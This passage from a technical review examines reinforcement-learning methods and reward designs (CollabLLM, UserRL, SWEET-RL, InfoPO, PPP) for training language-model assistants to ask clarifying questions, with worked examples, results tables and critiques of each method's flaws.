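Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, applied this idea to ambiguous factual queries. People who label preference data usually compare replies without seeing what happens next, so Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison by one exchange.

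Suppose a query has k accepted answers, y₁ to yₖ. For each one, a simulated user replies to the clarifying question as a person who expects that answer, and the model then gives its final answer ŷᵢ. The question's score is the share of users who get what they expected:

score = (1/k) Σᵢ [ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If two people ask who won the football final, one meaning soccer and the other American football, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores at most 0.5, while asking which sport they mean can score 1. If both people mean soccer, a correct direct answer and a good question both score 1. Zhang and colleagues break this tie in favour of the direct answer.

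They used these rankings to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, then tested the models on 1,960 search queries, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table gives the answers' F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation training only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by a reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
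| Always asks, questions ranked by the resulting answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, ranked by the resulting answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking questions by the answers they led to added four to six points over the single-reply reward model. The models learned less about when to ask than about what to ask. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time and had an F1 of 24.3. Asking equally often at random would have given 23.4.

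Asking clarifying questions also raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous queries from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that such questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated user knows the answer, unlike a real person asking a factual question. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but other replies could still contain hints, so the gain with real people would probably be smaller.

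### The multiturn-aware reward

CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the idea to longer conversations and to tasks such as writing and programming. Its multiturn-aware reward (MR) for a reply aₜ is the expected score of the whole conversation, given the history hₜ and that reply:

MR(aₜ | hₜ, g) = E[R(τ, g) | hₜ, aₜ]

To estimate it, a simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation several times from the same point. Since all the candidate replies share the same history, a difference between their average scores reflects the reply's effect on this simulated user, apart from sampling error. The conversation score has three parts:

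R(τ, g) = S(τ, g) − min(λN, 1) + J(τ)

S measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. N is the number of tokens (the words or parts of words that language models process), and λ is the deduction per token. J is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for how interactive the assistant was.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues stop after w further exchanges. They set w = 2 and simulate three continuations per reply. A question whose benefit appears only in the third exchange therefore gets no task score. Colin, the evasive Lisbon traveller, could still get his hotel within two exchanges after dodging one question, but not after dodging two.

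In this example, with invented scores and λ = 0.0005, the user wants the airport hotel:

| First reply | What happens next | Task | Length | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the guesthouse | User objects, assistant rebooks | 1 | −0.30 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Book the guesthouse | User objects, window ends | 0 | −0.35 | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| Book the guesthouse | User gives up | 0 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
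| Ask which type | User answers, assistant books | 1 | −0.15 | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| Ask which type | User answers, assistant books | 1 | −0.20 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Ask which type | User is vague, window ends | 0 | −0.20 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

The guess scores 0.27 on average and the question 1.28, so training favours the question. If the user had wanted the guesthouse, booking it at once might score 1 − 0.10 + 0.2 = 1.10. That is still less than the question's 1.28, but without the judge's score the guess would be higher, at 0.90 to the question's 0.48.

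The judge's instructions make such needless questions likely. They reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and describe the lowest-scoring assistant as one that asks few. An assistant that answers a complete request correctly at once may therefore get a low mark for interactivity.

The length deduction also doesn't penalise text beyond a certain length. For code and maths, λ is 0.0005, so the deduction reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. Before training, the assistant already averaged 3,400 tokens per maths conversation.

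### Turning the scores into training data

To create training conversations, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several replies at each turn and used MR to pick the chosen and rejected ones. They then added the chosen reply and the next simulated user message, and repeated the process until the conversation ended. This produced 1,500 conversations with 7,457 turns.

They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the chosen replies (supervised fine-tuning) and another on the pairs with offline DPO. They then trained the supervised model further with PPO and the offline DPO model with online DPO, using new MR scores for replies the models wrote themselves.

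DPO uses only which reply in each pair scored higher, not by how much. Zhang and colleagues average scores over users with different goals before ranking, so a question that helps all of them can rank above a guess that suits the majority. Wu and colleagues rank replies within a task that has a single goal. If those replies were scored only on task success and length, DPO would therefore favour guessing in the Lisbon example, as standard GRPO does. The interactivity score can correct this, but it can also make the assistant ask unnecessary questions.

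### The text-tokenising example

Wu and colleagues illustrate the reward with a user who wants a Python function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a language-processing library. In one reply, the assistant writes a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, none of which the user requested. In the other, the assistant asks which NLTK version to use, which method of splitting the user prefers and whether the function should handle errors, and says it assumes punctuation should stay.

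The simulated user does not know the version but answers the other questions, and the resulting function passes every test. After the first reply, the user corrects some of the assumptions, but the final code still fails.

| How the two replies are scored | Higher score |
|---|---|
| A judge rates the reply's helpfulness | The complete function |
| Task success only, without looking ahead | Neither, both score 0 |
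| Task, length and interactivity, without looking ahead | The questions, slightly |
| The same three parts, looking two or three exchanges ahead | The questions, by a wide margin |

The function looks like a finished solution, and the helpfulness judge has no evidence that the user will reject parts of it. The task score alone is no better, because the function is wrong and the questions contain no code. Only the continuations show that the questions lead to working code.

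This is one selected example, but Wu and colleagues also compared the rewards across their document-writing task. The reward with look-ahead produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than the same three-part score without it. This comparison is their most direct evidence that the continuations themselves help.

### Results on writing, code and maths

In the tests, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, with instructions to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. The document task is scored with BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in the final text overlap with those in a real article, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompted baseline is the untrained model with instructions to ask clarifying questions.

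| Measure | Untrained | Prompted | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Code, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths, accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| Documents, interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 92.0 |
| Code, interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths, interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Documents, tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
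| Code, tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,350 | 1,310 |
| Maths, tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,590 | 2,370 |

Wu and colleagues' headline result is that CollabLLM performs 18.5% better on the tasks than the best baseline. This is the average relative gain of online DPO over the prompted model. In absolute terms, online DPO gained 1.8 BLEU points, 2 percentage points on code and 4 on maths. The same absolute gain is larger in relative terms when the starting score is low, and the trained model still failed five in six maths problems.

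The maths test has 200 problems, so the gain is eight more correct solutions. If each model attempted each problem once, sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size. All three tasks improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these results. Some of the improvement may also come from learning from GPT-4o's replies, since GPT-4o is stronger than the model they trained.

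The reported 46.3% average gain in interactivity is weaker evidence. Interactivity is part of the training reward, so the gain shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for, but not that it served users better. The average also uses the untrained model's maths score of 44 as a baseline instead of the prompted model's 46. Using the prompted model as the baseline throughout would reduce the average gain to about 44%.

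### Asking more often is not the same as knowing when to ask

Wu and colleagues used Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, to test the online DPO model trained on code. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents, and the user asks where they went "when they left", which could mean leaving the zoo or leaving the child. The model should ask for clarification if a question is ambiguous and answer directly if it is not.

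| Model | Correct action, ambiguous | Correct action, clear | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% | 62.6% |

The trained model asked about three times as many of the necessary questions, but also about three times as many unnecessary ones, since its rate on clear questions rose from 9.6% to 27.7%. The improved average gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight. If p is the share of questions that are ambiguous, training changes the overall share of correct actions by

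0.366p − 0.181(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above about 0.33. If 100 of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, the trained model would ask 53 useful questions and 249 unnecessary ones, compared with 16 and 86 before training. It therefore learned something that carries over from code to stories, but it also learned to ask more often in general. Its F1 score was 55.1, slightly below GPT-4o's 56.6.

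On the project's website, Wu and colleagues agree that asking is not always better than answering and that the right choice depends on the objective. An objective that rewards interactivity for its own sake makes that choice harder to learn.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three randomly assigned assistants: the untrained model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. Participants first chose a topic and made notes on it. They then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, rating it from 1 to 10 after every three messages, and finally rated the finished document.

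CollabLLM's documents received an average rating of 8.50. Of the people who used it, 56.9% rated their document very good (9 to 10), compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. This difference of 17.6 percentage points appears to be the source of the paper's claim that satisfaction rose by 17.6%.

The gains look smaller against the best baseline on each measure. In a blog post for Microsoft, Wu and colleagues report gains of 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 points for the interaction, and a saving of 129 seconds. The saving matches the paper's finding that participants took 10.4% less time than with the untrained model, which implies that the time fell from about 21 minutes to about 18 and a half. Participants using the prompted model took longer than those using the untrained one, and one complained that it kept repeating questions.

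With about 67 people per assistant, a difference of 0.12 points could easily be due to chance. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.17. The time saving is more useful in practice, but it is also reported without a margin of error.

The design also suited an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to stay for eight exchanges, so an assistant got no credit for finishing in two. The instructions told them to answer the assistant's questions, and their notes gave them something to say. People outside a study may ignore the questions or leave. The positive result should also be weighed against Suh and colleagues' finding that training with role-played simulators did not improve performance with people.

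### The cost of simulating continuations

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, even with a window of two exchanges. Comparing just two replies at each turn, with three continuations of up to two exchanges each, requires up to 12 simulated exchanges per turn. The 7,457 turns in the offline data would therefore require up to almost 90,000 exchanges, and the judge would have to score about 45,000 continuations. Online training requires further simulation and scoring because the replies change as the model learns.

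Three continuations also give only a rough estimate. Suppose asking a question leads to success 90% of the time and guessing leads to success 60% of the time. If each reply's score is its number of successes in three continuations, the question will score higher than the guess 66% of the time, tie 27% of the time and score lower 7% of the time. More continuations would reduce these errors but require proportionally more computation.

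Giving every reply in a rollout the same trajectory score takes less computation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, used this method as a baseline on versions of the CollabLLM writing and maths tasks. With GRPO, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's BLEU score from 25.0 to 39.3, but its maths accuracy only from 25.8% to 26.4%. Writing scores can therefore improve substantially without simulating continuations for every reply, although this experiment did not directly compare the two methods.

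### Replications and successors in 2026

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce CollabLLM by training Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with CollabLLM's published code. BLEU rose from 32.2 to 33.1, which is within the variation between runs, and maths accuracy stayed at 82.3%. In the original experiment, the same kind of training had raised BLEU by 4.2 points and maths accuracy by 4.5.

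The replication is weak, but not a decisive failure. The researchers were proposing a rival method, and they tested only offline DPO, not the online version that performed best on maths in the original study. Gemma also had much less room to improve on maths than Llama-3.1-8B. Still, the result suggests that the offline gains depend on the model and that developers can't count on the reward alone to produce them.

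*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) keeps the basic idea but changes the score. It rewards task performance and deducts for the number of turns and the length of the messages, with no separate bonus for interactivity. This removes the direct incentive to ask questions for their own sake. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) reuses CollabLLM's data generation method and reward to train film recommenders.

*CollabSciReM* (2026) divides the reward for conversations about scientific research into conversational quality, scientific rigour and efficiency. Experts found its responses more novel and less often fabricated. However, it did not beat a general CollabLLM-style reward on every benchmark, and several of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

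## Dividing the reward among the turns of a conversation

Developers can avoid the computation needed for CollabLLM's simulated continuations by running each conversation once and dividing the reward among the assistant's messages, but they then have to decide which messages to credit. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trains models on Twenty Questions, in which a simulated user has a secret word and answers yes or no. The model is rewarded only for a correct guess, although it could hardly have guessed the word without its earlier questions.

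Standard GRPO gives every message in a rollout the same credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a useful question, a mistake and its later repair then all count equally. Rewarding each message only for its immediate effect undervalues good questions, which often achieve nothing until later. Researchers call the problem of working out how much each message contributed the credit assignment problem.

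### UserRL's eight environments

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of dividing the reward. They built eight environments in which the assistant can talk to a simulated user, search for information or submit an answer, depending on the task. Each message receives a turn reward, and a formula combines the turn rewards into a trajectory score.

| Environment | The assistant's task | What earns a turn reward |
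|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Book travel that suits the user | 0.2 for uncovering a preference or making a valid search, 0.8 or 1 for a suitable choice |
| TurtleGym | Explain the hidden twist in a strange story | Improving on its best explanation so far |
| FunctionGym | Discover a rule applied to four numbers | 1 for solving a test case |
| TauGym | Complete customer-service tasks from τ-bench | Completing the task |
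| PersuadeGym | Change the user's opinion | Each step towards disagreement |
| IntentionGym | Find out what a vague request leaves out | Asking about a missing detail |
| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user is thinking of | 1 for a correct guess |
| SearchGym | Answer questions using web searches | 1 for a correct answer |

TravelGym adapts UserBench, and IntentionGym adapts IN3. Qian and colleagues trained on the first five environments and kept the last three for testing.

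### From turn rewards to a training signal

In a conversation of T turns, the environment gives turn t a reward rₜ. UserRL converts rₜ into a signal sₜ in one of four ways. The last column shows the result when the assistant asks two questions that earn 0 and then gives an answer that earns 1.

| Method | Signal for turn t | Rewards 0, 0, 1 become |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | rₜ | 0, 0, 1 |
| Equalised | c, a constant | c, c, c |
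| Reward-to-go | Σⱼ₌ₜᵀ γʲ⁻ᵗ rⱼ | 0.64, 0.8, 1 |
| Exponential | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − e^(−k rₜ)) / (1 − e^(−k)) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |

Reward-to-go gives earlier questions part of the reward for a later success, with a discount factor γ of 0.8. The exponential method, with k = 2, raises small rewards, so that 0.2 becomes 0.69.

There are two formulas for the trajectory score, one summed and one discounted:

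R_sum = Σₜ rₜ

R_disc = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ

Turn rewards of (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) both sum to 1. With discounting, their scores are 0.64 and 1, so the conversation that succeeded sooner scores higher.

UserRL then compares each turn's signal with the trajectory scores of the whole group of rollouts:

A = (sₜ − μ) / (σ + η)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the trajectory scores, and η is a tiny constant. For a group made up of the two conversations above, with discounted scores, μ is 0.82 and σ is 0.18. Under the naive method, each of the two questions gets an advantage of (0 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −4.6, so training would discourage the questions even though they led to a correct answer. Qian and colleagues report that naive rewards made training collapse quickly. They attribute this to useful turns receiving zero advantage, but under their formula the advantage is negative.

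The formula makes no sense for the equalised method if c is the same number in every rollout, because every message in the group would then get the same advantage, whether its conversation succeeded or failed. Qian and colleagues say that the method mirrors the original GRPO, so c is probably each rollout's own trajectory score. In the example, every message in the slower conversation would then get −1 and every message in the faster one +1. But they do not state this, and *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the equalised method as using "length-normalized rewards", which suggests a different calculation. Anyone reproducing the results should check how the published code computes c.

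### What discounting does to questions

A discount of 0.8 reduces later rewards by a fifth for each turn that passes. For the Lisbon traveller, asking one question and then booking the right hotel scores 0.8. Booking the guesthouse at once succeeds with probability 0.6. If a wrong booking carries no penalty and the assistant can correct it on the next turn, guessing scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 on average, which is more than asking scores. UserRL's default settings deduct nothing for wrong answers, so discounting can encourage trial and error when there are few possibilities. When there are hundreds of possible answers, as in a guessing game, asking questions is still worthwhile.

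TravelGym's reward of 0.2 for uncovering a preference offsets the discount. A successful question earns 0.2 but delays later rewards by one turn, which multiplies them by 0.8. If the rest of the conversation is worth 1, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, the same as without the question. If scores were summed without a discount, the total would be 1.2, and each further preference would add another 0.2 even if knowing it did not change the booking.

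### Rewards for clarifying and for persuading

IntentionGym avoids the credit problem by rewarding a question as soon as the assistant asks it. A question about a missing detail earns 1.0 if the detail's importance is high, 0.7 if it is medium and 0.4 if it is low. The environment deducts 0.2 for each additional detail the same question covers. In the yoga example from IN3, asking about the city and then about what "best" means earns 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7. Asking about both at once earns 1.5 if the environment adds the two rewards before making the deduction, which the paper does not specify.

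This reward requires a prewritten list of missing details. A judge compares each of the assistant's questions with the list, while the simulated user, who has not seen the list, makes up a plausible answer. The assistant therefore gets credit for asking about the right subject without having to show that it can use the answer.

PersuadeGym instead rewards the assistant for changing a simulated user's opinion. The user begins by strongly agreeing with a controversial statement, and the assistant argues against it. The opinion scale has seven positions from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and each step towards disagreement earns one sixth of a point, so moving the user to "Neutral" earns 0.5. The reward does not depend on whether the statement is true or whether the user wanted to reconsider it. The assistant learns to move opinions in a direction chosen in advance, and accuracy affects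 the reward only if the simulated user notices errors.

The reward, at least as described, also has a loophole because it does not penalize steps back towards agreement. An assistant earns 0.83 if the user reaches "Neutral", returns to "Agree" and then reaches "Neutral" again, which is more than it earns if the user stays at "Neutral". A developer who wants an assistant to serve users' own goals has good reason to leave this environment out of training. UserRL includes it and counts greater persuasion as an improvement in its average score.

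### What UserRL found

Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them with GPT-4o as the simulated user.

| Turn signal | Trajectory score | Average, 8B model | Average, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised | Discounted | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Exponential | Discounted | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Equalised | Summed | 0.508 | 0.466 |

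Discounting raised the 8B model's score in seven of the eight environments. In TauGym, the model solved 30 of 165 tasks with discounting and 35 without it. The average weights each environment by its number of test tasks. TravelGym has 471 of the 1,010 tasks and accounts for more than half of the 8B model's gain.

Qian and colleagues conclude from these results that the trajectory score matters more than how credit is divided among turns. The table supports this only for the simple formulas they tried. The exponential method gives every zero-reward message the same signal, whether it was a clever question or an irrelevant remark. Reward-to-go gives more credit to messages closer to a success, even if the decisive question came first. Qian and colleagues acknowledge both faults. More informative turn rewards can make a large difference in other tasks. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in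 LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (2025), an agent that received them gave answers that exactly matched the correct one 50% of the time, against 20% to 30% for the baselines.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning also helped. Qian and colleagues first trained the models on 1,000 of the best conversations in which GPT-4o played both the assistant and the user. On some tasks this more than doubled the final score, and models without it stopped improving early. Kong and colleagues later trained Qwen3-4B with UserRL's best reward setting but without the supervised stage. Their model scored lower than the original in six of the eight environments, most clearly in FunctionGym (0.095 against 0.333), but higher in TravelGym and PersuadeGym. They also used a different simulated user, so skipping the supervised stage may not explain the whole difference.

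A training run needs up to about 4 million replies from the simulated user, so Qian and colleagues used the freely available Qwen3-32B to generate them. Replacing it with GPT-4o generally improved the results. But GPT-4o also simulated the user in the tests, and the researchers note that the assistant may simply have adapted to how GPT-4o replies. Assistants trained with Qwen3-32B still did well when tested with GPT-4o, which is the more useful result.

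### Five students and two guessing games

Qian and colleagues also replaced the simulated user, GPT-4o, with people in TurtleGym and TelepathyGym. Five doctoral students in computer science divided the tasks among themselves and judged the assistant's questions and guesses against the correct answers. In TelepathyGym, the 4B and 8B models each identified 32 of 41 items with the students, compared with 25 and 23 with GPT-4o. In TurtleGym, the 4B model's score rose from 0.184 with GPT-4o to 0.295 with the students.

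The students made the games easier by sometimes adding hints, such as roughly how long ago an event took place, whereas GPT-4o answered only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". Qian and colleagues call the test preliminary and suggest that people naturally treat the assistant as a collaborator. The students did not play with an untrained model or with one trained on summed scores, so the test cannot show that training, or discounting, made the assistant better for people. The students also had no needs of their own for the assistant to meet.

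### SWEET-RL: a critic that knows the answer

*MICA* (2026), which trains models for emotional support, explains why it is impractical to find the best turns by comparing the third message of one rollout with the third message of another. Conversations diverge after the first reply, so the two messages respond to different situations. Trying four replies to the same situation at every turn would avoid this problem, but it would produce 1,024 conversations after five turns.

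*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a critic, a model that scores individual messages. It uses two kinds of task. In one, the assistant writes a Python function from a brief description and can question a simulated user for up to ten rounds. The final code earns a reward of 1 if it passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In the other, the assistant designs a web page, and the simulated user describes how each draft differs from the intended page.

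During training the critic sees the reference solution c, which the assistant never sees. It estimates the advantage of a message a, given the conversation o:

A(o, a, c) = Q(o, a, c) − V(o, c)

Q is the expected reward after sending that message, and V is the expected reward averaged over the messages the assistant might send. Suppose the reference function treats missing values as zero, and the assistant asks how to handle them. If V is 0.5 and Q is 0.8 for this question, the question's advantage is Q − V = 0.3. A critic with access to the reference function can estimate this advantage before the assistant has written any code.

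The critic learns from pairs of conversations with different final results. Training adjusts its scores so that the messages in the better conversation add up to more than those in the worse one. For conversations 1 and 2, the predicted probability that conversation 1 is better is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ΣA₁ − ΣA₂)))

The critic's scores then serve as the reward for each turn when training the assistant. Zhou and colleagues report that this method's success and win rates are six percentage points higher than those of other multi-turn training methods.

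The method requires a reference solution, or at least a detailed card like Ruth's. A critic given the hidden goal will also reward a lucky guess, so training still needs tasks in which the same request comes from users with different goals.

### InfoPO: rewarding answers that change the next step

InfoPO, published in 2026, scores a question without a reference solution. It measures how much the user's answer changes what the assistant does next. The method takes the assistant's actual next message and calculates its probability twice, once with the user's answer o in the history and once with the words "No information found" in its place. The difference becomes the reward for the question:

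r_info = (1/L) Σₖ [log π(yₖ | h, o, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) − log π(yₖ | h, ∅, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

The next message consists of L tokens, y₁ to y_L. The history h includes the question, and ∅ is the placeholder text.

In this example, a hotel booking is a single token. Without an answer to its question, the assistant would book the guesthouse with probability 0.6 and the airport hotel with probability 0.4. If the user answers that they want the airport hotel, the probability of booking it rises to 0.9, so the question earns a reward of log(0.9 / 0.4) = 0.81. A question about breakfast that leaves the probabilities unchanged earns 0.

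This reward is most useful when all the rollouts in a group end equally well or equally badly, because GRPO then has no differences to learn from. Early in training, Kong and colleagues found this in 31% to 42% of groups in UserRL's environments and SWEET-RL's tasks, and in 76% to 81% of groups on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. InfoPO therefore adds the information reward to the usual advantage with a weight that depends on the spread σ of the final scores:

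A = A_outcome + β g A_info, where g = 1 / (1 + e^(σ/κ))

A_info is the information reward after normalisation within the group, and β and κ are constants. The gate g is 0.5 when all the final scores are equal and shrinks as they spread out. The assistant can then still learn from a conversation with good questions but a failed final step.

The table gives plain averages over 13 measures, so its figures are not comparable with UserRL's weighted averages.

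| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| UserRL's best reward setting | 0.395 | 0.416 |
| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |

Qwen3-4B did slightly worse after training with the information reward alone than with no training. A misleading or misunderstood answer can change the assistant's next step without improving it. Kong and colleagues prove that an assistant needs a minimum amount of information to identify a hidden goal reliably, but this does not mean that more information always leads to success. Their proof uses the total change in log probability, while the training reward averages that change over the tokens.

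The researchers checked whether the assistant had learned to ask broad questions that merely produce long answers. Of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were specific clarifying questions and 12.4% were general open ones. Without the gate, general questions became much more common and conversations grew longer. Calculating the extra probabilities increased training time by about 63% on average.

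*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also scores questions by information gain but uses the task's known correct answer to do so. This should make it harder to earn a reward for a change in the wrong direction, but many conversations have no single correct answer. For these, *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing users' emotions, takes the reward for each turn from the simulated user. The simulator already updates the user's emotional state and relationship with the assistant after each reply, and *EIBench* uses the change as the reward, so it needs no other judge.

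## Putting a price on questions

Suppose two rollouts of the Lisbon booking both end with the right hotel, but the assistant asks one question in the first and six in the second, including one that makes Ruth search for hotels herself. A reward for task success scores both the same, and if six-question conversations succeed even slightly more often, training favours them. Turn rewards can identify questions that helped, but a helpful question can still take the user more effort to answer than it was worth. Researchers have therefore tried deducting points for burdensome questions and limiting how many questions the user will answer.

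### UserVille: from 194 words to 11

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, deduct points according to how much work an agent's question gives the user. Their method, PPP (productivity, proactivity and personalization), trains agents in UserVille, an environment of simulated users. In the main task, the agent reads a bug report and names the functions that need editing. In the other, it searches documents to answer an obscure factual question. The agent can question the user at any point.

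A language model makes each precise original prompt vague by keeping at most one key detail and generalising or removing the rest. This cuts the average software prompt from 193.8 words to 11.4 and the average research prompt from 97.1 to 17.8. One research prompt gives the history of a teenager who went missing several times between 2014 and 2018, and ends with a question about what colour shirt the teenager was wearing in 2018. The vague version contains only a question about the shirt, with nothing to identify the teenager. The simulated user still has the precise prompt and uses it to answer the assistant's questions.

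LHAW removes one or two details and checks whether each removal matters, whereas Sun and colleagues remove nearly everything at once and report the overall effect. Their agent's F1 score for locating functions was 64.5 with precise prompts and 44.1 with vague ones. They present these figures in the introduction as the gain from asking questions, but their results section shows that the agent could not ask questions in either case.

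### Twenty preferences about being asked

Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about how the agent should ask questions. Sun and colleagues used 12 of these for training and the other 8 for testing.

| What the preference concerns | In training | Only in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Number and timing | No questions; at least three; only at the start; all in one message; one at a time; only after the agent has tried by itself | – |
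| Wording and format | Short; detailed; multiple choice | Italian; five languages; all capitals; no commas; JSON (a data format); a joke; exactly three sentences; excerpts from code or documents |
| The user's knowledge | Expert; amateur | – |
| None | No preference | – |

The agent's compliance with the eight new preferences improved during training. When Sun and colleagues left out the reward for following preferences, compliance with the JSON preference fell from about 100% to about 30%. But all eight preferences concern format, so the test does not show how the agent would treat a new kind of limit on when or how often to ask. The untrained agent followed the JSON preference almost perfectly, which suggests that it is told the preference and so has an easier task than discovering an unstated one.

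### Low, medium and high effort

After each question, the language model playing the user classifies the effort of answering it. Here is how the classes would apply to Ruth:

| Effort | Rule | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The answer is in the precise prompt | "What is your budget?" | +0.05 in total if every question is low-effort |
| Medium | The user cannot or will not answer | "Alfama or Graça?" | −0.1 per question |
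| High | The user answers with information from outside the precise prompt | "Which guesthouses near the castle have a lift?" | −0.5 per question |

The penalty for a high-effort question is five times that for a medium-effort one, even though only the high-effort question produces an answer. This is reasonable when the agent could have looked up the answer itself, but less so when only the user can, for example because the error message is on the user's computer.

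The total reward is

R = R_task + R_effort + R_preference

The last part is +0.05 if the agent fully follows the user's preference. Violations reduce it by 0.1 for each question that is too long for a user who wants short ones, by 0.5 for each open question to a user who wants multiple choice, and by 1 for asking anything of a user who wants no questions.

Take two conversations that both earn a task score of 0.6 and keep to the preference:

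| Conversation | Task | Effort | Preference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One low-effort question | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.70 |
| One high-effort question | 0.60 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.15 |

Under PPP, a high-effort question is worth asking only if it raises the task score by more than 0.5. That threshold is higher than the break-even penalty of 0.4 in the original Lisbon example. Low-effort questions carry no penalty. Ten of them earn the same reward as one unless the user's preference limits the number, so PPP does little to stop an agent from asking a long series of them.

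### What clipping does to the reward

Before comparing a rollout with the others in its group, Sun and colleagues clip its reward to the range from 0 to 1. These examples assume that the agent keeps to the user's preference:

| Task score | Questions | Reward before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One low-effort | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | One medium-effort | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | One high-effort | 0.55 | 0.55 |
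| 0 | One low-effort | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | One high-effort | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| 0 | Five high-effort | −2.45 | 0.00 |

On a fully solved task, clipping removes the bonuses but leaves most of the penalties, and the gap in reward between a low-effort and a medium-effort question shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05. On a failed task, clipping keeps the small bonuses but removes the large penalties, so an agent that fails after five burdensome questions scores the same as one that fails after only one. The agent therefore learns little from failed conversations about limiting burdensome questions. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) goes further and adds its reward for good questions only when the final answer is correct.

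The published formula for the advantage has a peculiarity that anyone reproducing the method should check against the code. It clips each rollout's own reward but subtracts the mean of the unclipped rewards:

A = (clip(R, 0, 1) − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose half the rollouts in a group score 1.10 and half score 0.95. The mean is 1.025 and the standard deviation is 0.075. The better rollouts, whose rewards are clipped to 1, get an advantage of −0.33, and the worse ones get −1, so training would discourage even the best conversations. If the mean and standard deviation were also computed from clipped rewards, the advantages would be +1 and −1.

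### What each part of the reward taught

Sun and colleagues trained versions of Seed-OSS-36B with different parts of the reward left out. GPT-5-Nano simulated the users. Question quality in the table is the percentage of conversations in which no question took the user more than low effort to answer. A conversation also fails if the agent answers a vague prompt wrongly without asking anything, since the user then has to find and correct the mistake.

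| Training reward | Code location, F1 | Question quality, code | Preference kept, code | Research, correct | Question quality, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 |
| Task and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 |
| All three (PPP) | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 |

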